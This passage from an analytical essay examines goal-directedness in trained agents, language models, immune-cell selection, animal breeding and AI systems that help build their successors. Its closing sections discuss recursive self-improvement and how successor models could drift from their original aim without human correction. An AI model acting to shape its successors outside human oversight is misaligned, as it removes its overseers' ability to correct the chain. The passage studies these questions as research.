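We can apply this to a simplified runner that chooses between left and right and always goes right, where the level ends. If the coin is always on the right, the runner scores 0.69 both for reaching the end of the level and for reaching the coin. If the coin is equally likely to be on either side, the runner still scores 0.69 for the end of the level but 0 for the coin, because the coin, which training rewarded, no longer helps predict the runner's choices.

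But the runner gets the top score for reaching the end of the level, although it may have no goal, only a habit of going right. A stone that always rolled to the right would get the same score. Levels that end on the left or have walls in the way could test this. If the runner went around the walls and still reached the end of the level, it would be persistent and plastic with respect to reaching it. The score also doesn't distinguish seeking from avoiding, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent avoidance isn't an accident either, and they mention a version of the score that gives avoidance a negative sign.

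### Feedback and persistence

Language models are easier to test for persistence, since one can tell them what to do and then interfere. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to build towers in a simulated world of blocks. They wanted to separate a model's ability from its tendency to use that ability, so they defined

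goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

Suppose that two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and that a model measures well enough to build one of 17 cm. If it builds one of 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.75. To estimate how well a model would perform with full use of its abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately, then simulated the larger task with the model using every skill as well as it had in those tests.

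In one task, the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and, a fifth of the time, inserted an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. After every action the model received a description of the blocks, so it could notice and correct errors. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they built nearly as well as their separate test scores predicted. This is evidence that they used feedback and persisted. In another test, a tower fell once it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, models that scored higher on goal-directedness tended to rebuild more.

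The models did worse when they had to gather information. Each measurement of a block was typically off by about 10%, and averaging 16 measurements would have reduced the error to about 2.5%. But every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but then started building. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, and telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" only partly made up its shortfall.

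Apparent persistence can be misleading. The weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating an action, so a long run of measurements may be a loop rather than an effort to reduce an error. A low score is also ambiguous, because Everitt and colleagues point out that companies may have trained their models to keep answers short, in which case a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal. The models date from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how persistent later models are.

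### Plasticity

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, on square grids. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time toward a goal square. They varied the grid size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and the walls from none to a full maze.

They also mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the start and the goal, and found no significant differences in performance. A model that relied on memorised turns or a bias towards certain directions should have done worse on some versions, so the result is evidence of plasticity.

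However, a simple rule of stepping toward the goal would do equally well on mirrored and rotated grids. This rule always works on grids without walls, where the model made the best move every time. In full mazes, where a direct step often leads to a dead end, the model made the best move only 67% of the time. Some of the apparent plasticity may therefore come from a rule that works in open spaces but often fails in mazes.

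Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model would pursue a useless object. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through in every run. After they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up that key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its behavior resembles that of Dickinson's rats that go on pressing a lever for food they no longer want. But the model still reached the goal in 99% of runs without the door, so the key usually caused no more than a detour.

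### Internal search

Reaching a goal by different routes doesn't show that a system considers routes before it moves. The best evidence that a network can learn to consider routes in advance without a built-in planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in model of the game. The agent had memory and ran three rounds of internal computation before each move. Both features fit the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues listed. Sokoban also rewards looking ahead, because pushing a box into a corner may make the puzzle impossible to finish.

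Bush and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. Both did much better than probes given only the board. The predicted moves usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, so they looked like a plan. The paths grew from both ends, and the agent sometimes replaced a path that was blocked.

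When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves at the start, its internal plans became better predictors of what it did afterwards. These plans emerged at about the same stage of training as the agent's ability to solve more puzzles when given extra waiting time.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans caused the behaviour by building levels with a short route and a long one, then altering the agent's internal activity to represent a plan for the long route. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent solved by the long route after these alterations and after alterations of similar size in random directions.

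| Layer of the network | Agent's path, plan altered | Agent's path, random alteration | Box's path, plan altered | Box's path, random alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

These effects are large and hard to explain if the agent only follows rules of thumb. But the results of the random alterations varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's path, and the 200 levels of each type were rotated and mirrored versions of only 25. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, rather than just forming them, consists mostly of examples. Bush and colleagues did not locate a formula for rating plans inside the network, so the agent may not satisfy the strict definition of an optimizer. They also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple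 version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

For language models, the evidence of search is weaker. Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's internal map of the grid. The map was correct for about 75% of squares before the model wrote out its reasoning and about 60% afterwards, and it showed the agent and the goal in roughly the right places. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on this map. This suggests the model was pursuing the goal using an inaccurate map.

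But overall, the model's moves fit the real grid better than they fit the reconstructed map, which is odd if the map guides them. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because their method picks a single most likely position for the agent and for the goal when the model's own representation is blurred. Allowing for several likely positions improved the fit, but it also gave each move more ways to count as correct, so we would expect some improvement even if the map played no part.

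Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves. After the model had reasoned, the probe got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It got all of the first five moves right in only 7% of cases at best, still well above the 0.1% expected by chance. These results don't show that the model compared several routes, because it could represent its next few moves just by having settled on a direction.

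Altering the language model's internal activity was also much less effective than in Sokoban. Changing single layers at the positions where the probes could read the map had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when Arghal and colleagues altered all the layers at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the move. So a probe can find a map or a plan that the network may not be using in that form.

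## Cases in which process and product are entangled

In most of the examples so far, the selecting process and its product were easy to tell apart. Training, for example, set the pole balancer's weights and then stopped. The two are harder to tell apart when an animal contains a selecting process of its own, when a person with a goal does the selecting, or when products change the process that makes their successors.

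### Selection inside an animal

B cells are white blood cells whose descendants make antibodies, the proteins that stick to viruses and other invaders. Each B cell carries a receptor with the same binding shape as the antibody it could make. When a virus arrives, some B cells happen to bind it, often weakly. They gather in germinal centres, temporary structures in the lymph nodes and spleen, where their binding often becomes tens or even hundreds of times stronger within a week or two. Sprumont and Bannard (2026) review how this happens in *Germinal Center Selection and Plasma Cell Differentiation*.

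The B cells divide, and an enzyme introduces errors into their antibody genes. Each daughter cell has about a two-thirds chance of getting at least one. The errors occur whether or not they help. Sprumont and Bannard cite estimates that 1–2% of them improve binding, about 15% weaken it, and about 30% damage the receptor. Cells that lose their receptor die within hours. The rest move to a neighbouring zone, where they pull bits of the virus off the surface of other cells and display the fragments to helper T cells. A cell that binds better captures more, displays more and so receives more help. It then goes back and divides twice on average, though an exceptionally successful cell may divide up to ten times. The cycle takes about a day.

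Small advantages compound quickly at this pace. If a better binder divides three times per cycle while its competitors divide twice, and all die at the same rate, its numbers double relative to theirs every day. A variant that starts as one cell in a thousand will make up about half the population after ten days.

Immunologists disagree about what the T cells' help does. On the usual view, it determines which B cells divide again. *Competition for refuelling rather than cyclic re-entry initiation evident in germinal centers* cites an estimate that 70–90% of cells fail this selection and die. Sprumont and Bannard think the help works more like fuel. In a mouse experiment, B cells that had lost the ability to display fragments still began to divide again, but didn't switch on the genes that prepare a cell for further growth. Sprumont and Bannard acknowledge that this rests largely on a single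 study.

The experimenters could cut the link between binding well and multiplying, which matters for the tests of goal-directedness. In the population of self-copying heaters, that link consisted of many separate deaths. The germinal centre has a specific mechanism that grades the cells, so it meets the independence condition more clearly than a wild population does. But the T cells only favour some cells over their neighbours, and nothing in the germinal centre records how tight the binding should be.

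| System | Supposed end state | Persistent and plastic? |
|---|---|---|
| Single B cell | Tighter binding | No, it has no way to improve its own receptor |
| Population of B cells | Tighter binding on average | Yes, while mutation and competition continue |
| Population of B cells | Only the tightest binders left | No, weak binders persist |
| Animal | Freedom from the infection | Yes, within limits |

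The weak binders were discovered fairly recently. In experiments where all the B cells started with the same receptor, selection looked strict. More than 80% of the plasma cells, which secrete the antibodies, bound strongly when over three quarters of the B cells in the germinal centres still lacked the decisive mutation. But in mice with influenza, whose B cells start with many different receptors, the plasma cells varied in binding strength about as much as the B cells they came from. Other researchers found that binding strength varied more than a thousandfold within single germinal centres.

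This makes more sense if the end state that matters is the animal's. An antibody that binds tightly to a part of the virus that the virus doesn't need does little to stop the infection. Sprumont and Bannard point out that evolution favoured protection rather than tight binding itself. So tighter average binding is an end state of the cell population, but the purpose of the whole arrangement is protection, and an animal can have plenty of tightly binding antibodies without being well protected.

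Germinal centres would keep selecting for tight binding even if it stopped protecting animals, just as the rewired thermostat kept switching its heater on. Only natural selection among animals could change what germinal centres select for.

### Learning from trial and error

A rat in a cage with a lever sniffs, climbs and scratches, and eventually presses the lever and gets food. Over time, it presses the lever more and does the other things less. This is also a selection process inside a product of natural selection, but it selects among actions instead of cells.

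*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes such arrangements as two nested processes. The outer process, natural selection, is slow but depends on what counts, survival and reproduction. It shapes an inner process that learns much faster but may be misguided. The essay illustrates the slowness with a business owner who makes millions of decisions and whose only feedback is whether the firm goes bankrupt. A rat that could learn only from dying would be even worse off. Food after each lever press gives the rat much more information, but this reward is an imperfect guide. Rats will also work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no energy, and nothing in their learning corrects this as long as the taste stays pleasant.

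The rat's learning is persistent and plastic with respect to getting food, but the habit it produces may not be. Dickinson's rats, for example, kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. The rat is therefore a goal-directed system that contains a selecting process whose product may have no goal.

Learning within a prompt is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* mentions that GPT-3, an early language model, could learn a task from a few examples in its input. Given three English words with their French translations, such a model may translate a fourth, although its weights stay the same. This is learning, but it may not be selection, because we can't tell from the correct answer whether the network internally generated several candidates and dropped the bad ones. The case is clearer when a model writes a program, runs it against tests and rewrites it until it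 passes. The deployed system then visibly produces and discards candidates, and it is persistent with respect to passing the tests.

### Breeders and developers

Pigeons usually have 12 tail feathers, but fantails can have 30 or more because breeders wanted more. Suppose a breeder always mates birds that average two more feathers than the flock, and half of that difference is hereditary. Each generation will average one more feather than the last, so getting from 12 to 30 will take 18 generations if enough new variation keeps appearing.

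A wild lineage does not meet the criterion of having an inner state that represents its end state. A flock together with its breeder does, because the breeder has a picture of the tail they want and compares birds with it. If an illness kills the birds with the largest tails, the breeder starts again from the best of the rest. The flock alone has no such picture, and if the breeder loses interest, the number of tail feathers will stop moving toward 30.

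Selective breeding can produce animals that share the breeder's goal and animals that don't. Breeders select fantail pigeons for big tails, but a fantail isn't trying to have a big tail. Breeders select racing pigeons for flying home, and a racing pigeon blown off course does correct its flight toward home. Both breeders select in the same way, so we have to test the bird to find out whether it shares the breeder's goal.

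AI developers intervene at more points than a breeder can, choosing the data, the reward and which training run to keep. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is changing its training data and reinforcement learning environments so that its models fit human values better. Early in training, OpenAI measures progress mainly by how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen, then uses other methods to bring out particular abilities.

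Choosing among training runs can select for a goal when the training itself can't. In the example of the button and the lamp, button-seekers and lamp-seekers earned the same reward, but button-seekers were three times as likely to arise. A developer who trains ten networks has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of getting at least one lamp-seeker, and can find it by disconnecting the button and checking which network looks for another way to light the lamp. With three runs the chance is 58%. If the developer keeps that network, the preference for lamp-seekers is the developer's, and we would miss it if we examined only the update rule. The developer may also keep a network that passes this test for some reason other than seeking to light the lamp.

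### A "no teleology" condition

If natural selection is simply the differential reproduction of genes, as Ayala defines it, then pigeon breeding counts as natural selection. One suggestion is to exclude breeding by adding a "no teleology" condition to the definition, so that a process counts only if no goal directs it.

To apply the condition, we have to decide where a goal might come in and what kind of goal matters. A goal could affect mutation, if useful variants arose because they were useful, or selection, if some variants survived because of an end they served. It might be agential, meaning that somebody intends it, or natural, meaning that a process tends toward an end without anyone intending it, as Bergson supposed of his *élan vital*.

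| Case | How variants arise | What decides which remain | Free of goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in a pond | Blind errors | Conditions in the pond | Yes, unless McShea is right about lineages |
| Pigeon breeding | Blind errors | A person who wants a certain kind of bird | No |
| Mate choice | Blind errors | The preferences of other animals | Depends on what the goal must be about |
| Antibody maturation | Blind errors, but the body controls where and when | Competition for T cells' help | Depends on whether a function counts as a goal |
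| Gradient descent | Changes that follow the slope of the error | The developer, who keeps one run | No |

Mate choice is the hardest of these cases for the agential version. A peahen may well have a goal when she picks a peacock with a showy tail. If any goal-directed choice disqualifies a process from being natural selection, then very little of animal evolution is a result of natural selection. That would exclude peacocks' tails and also the speed of deer, since wolves choose which deer to chase.

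A better requirement for natural selection is that nobody aims at the change in the population. The peahen wants a mate and the wolf wants a meal, but neither is trying to shape future generations of peacocks or deer, whereas a breeder is trying to shape future generations of animals. By this criterion, a shepherd who keeps the best dogs because they are useful, with no thought of improving the breed, is taking part in natural selection, which seems acceptable.

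Antibody maturation is a difficult case because of how its mutations are produced. No individual error is aimed at better binding. But the enzyme that causes the mutations works mainly on the part of the gene that shapes the binding site, and Sprumont and Bannard report that the cells suppress this enzyme during most of some large bursts of division, so that a successful receptor multiplies before it mutates further. This arrangement presumably evolved because it makes useful variants more likely to appear and survive. Whether it violates the "no teleology" condition depends on whether having a function counts as natural teleology, which the condition doesn't specify.

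In gradient descent, both the changes and the selection are directed. The program calculates which direction lowers the error, and a developer chose how to measure the error and decides which network to keep. A genetic algorithm makes random changes and selects with a scoring formula, so only its selection is directed.

The condition is a reasonable way to sort these cases, but it can't help us decide whether lineages have goals. If the definition of natural selection requires the absence of goals, then "natural selection has no goals" is true by definition, which is what McShea complained about in Pittendrigh and Mayr. McShea could accept the new definition and reply that evolution then contains less natural selection than biologists thought. The condition also doesn't affect how a population changes, since the heaters' mean set point follows the same path whether or not an inspector scraps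 them.

### Organisms that change their own selection

Beavers build dams, and the resulting ponds affect which beavers do well, including beavers born long after the builders died. Biologists call this niche construction. It changes how natural selection acts on beavers, though no beaver aims at that change. A beaver repairs its dam when water runs through it, so it is persistent in holding the water back, but it has no goal concerning the feet or teeth of its descendants.

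Niche construction can nevertheless affect whether the lineage passes the tests. In the heater example, the best set point was 20 degrees whatever the heaters did. Now let the plants adapt to the heaters. For every degree that the heaters' mean is below 20, the best set point also falls, by *c* degrees. Selection still closes a tenth of the gap between the mean and the current best in each generation, so the distance between the mean and 20 shrinks by the fraction

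0.1 × (1 − *c*)

| *c* | Best set point at the start, with the mean at 15 | Mean after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18.3 |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 17.0 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 1.5 | 12.5 | 11.9 |

When *c* is 1, the plants adapt completely and any mean is as good as any other. If a bad batch of parts lowers the mean by 2 degrees, the mean stays at the lower value, so the population is no longer persistent with respect to any particular temperature. When *c* is 1.5, selection still moves the mean toward the current best set point, but the best set point moves away faster than the mean can follow. Meanwhile, each heater controls its own room as well as before. Whether the lineage is goal-directed by the cybernetic criteria therefore depends on how strongly its members affect their surroundings, and we can't determine this by studying selection alone or the heaters alone.

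### AI systems that help to build their successors

AI research by AI systems combines niche construction with something closer to breeding. Beavers are niche constructors because their dams change the selection pressures on their descendants, but they can't picture those descendants. A language model can read a description of the model it is helping to build, much as a breeder can have a particular kind of animal in mind.

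Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes metrics for the public to follow, including the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads". According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, this share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from 0 to 5 from the research group Epoch AI. At that level, a person gives only a general instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the task. At the highest level, the AI works without human involvement. Anthropic says Claude hasn't reached this level in any of the work the company measured.

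Anthropic derived the 26% figure itself from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. More generally, *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, found that evidence on the automation of AI research also came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

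In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This estimate concerns the speed of progress, so it neither confirms nor updates the 26%. It is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the speedup could help others go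 faster. He also wrote that, on METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

For now, people still supply much of the direction. They write the general instructions and decide when to train. Mathur reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards. A Claude model that improves some training code may be persistent and plastic in making that code faster. That doesn't show that it has any goal concerning its successor, just as repairing a dam doesn't show that a beaver has plans for its descendants. As in the experiment with the mouse and the cheese, one could test for such a goal by telling the model that the code will no longer go into a successor and seeing whether its work changes.

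Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a further stage, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor entirely on its own. The company says this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable. If it did happen, systems that may well have goals would carry out every step of the process, but the process as a whole wouldn't necessarily have a goal.

A chain of models can drift from its original aim even if each model tries to give its successor the same aim that it has. Suppose each model misses by a random amount, typically 1 unit on some scale. The misses accumulate, so the aim is typically about 3.2 units from where it began after ten generations, and 10 units away after a hundred. Nothing brings it back, because each model compares its successor only with itself. The chain therefore isn't persistent with respect to the original aim. If people with a record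 of that aim removed half of the accumulated deviation before each new model was trained, the deviation would typically stay near 1.2 units however long the chain became. These people would do for the chain what natural selection does for the rat's learning in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*.

### More levels, and a limit

The distinction between process and product still holds in these cases, but the same thing can be both. A germinal centre is a product of natural selection and also a process that produces antibodies, much as a woman can be both a daughter and a mother. Such descriptions are clear as long as we say what produced the thing or what it produces. A Claude model is likewise the product of one training run and may be part of the process behind the next. Describing this takes three or four levels rather than two, and we also have to say which generation we mean.

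The distinction would be harder to apply to a system that kept rewriting its own weights while it acted. We could stop training the pole balancer and then push the pole, but this system would have no finished product to test, and stopping the changes might remove the ability we wanted to test. A rat is somewhat like this, since it learns as it acts. Experimenters can still separate what it does in the next few seconds from what it learns over several days, because it acts so much faster than it learns. That method would fail if a system changed its weights as quickly as it chose its actions, and there might be no clear answer to whether a given correction came from the process or the product.
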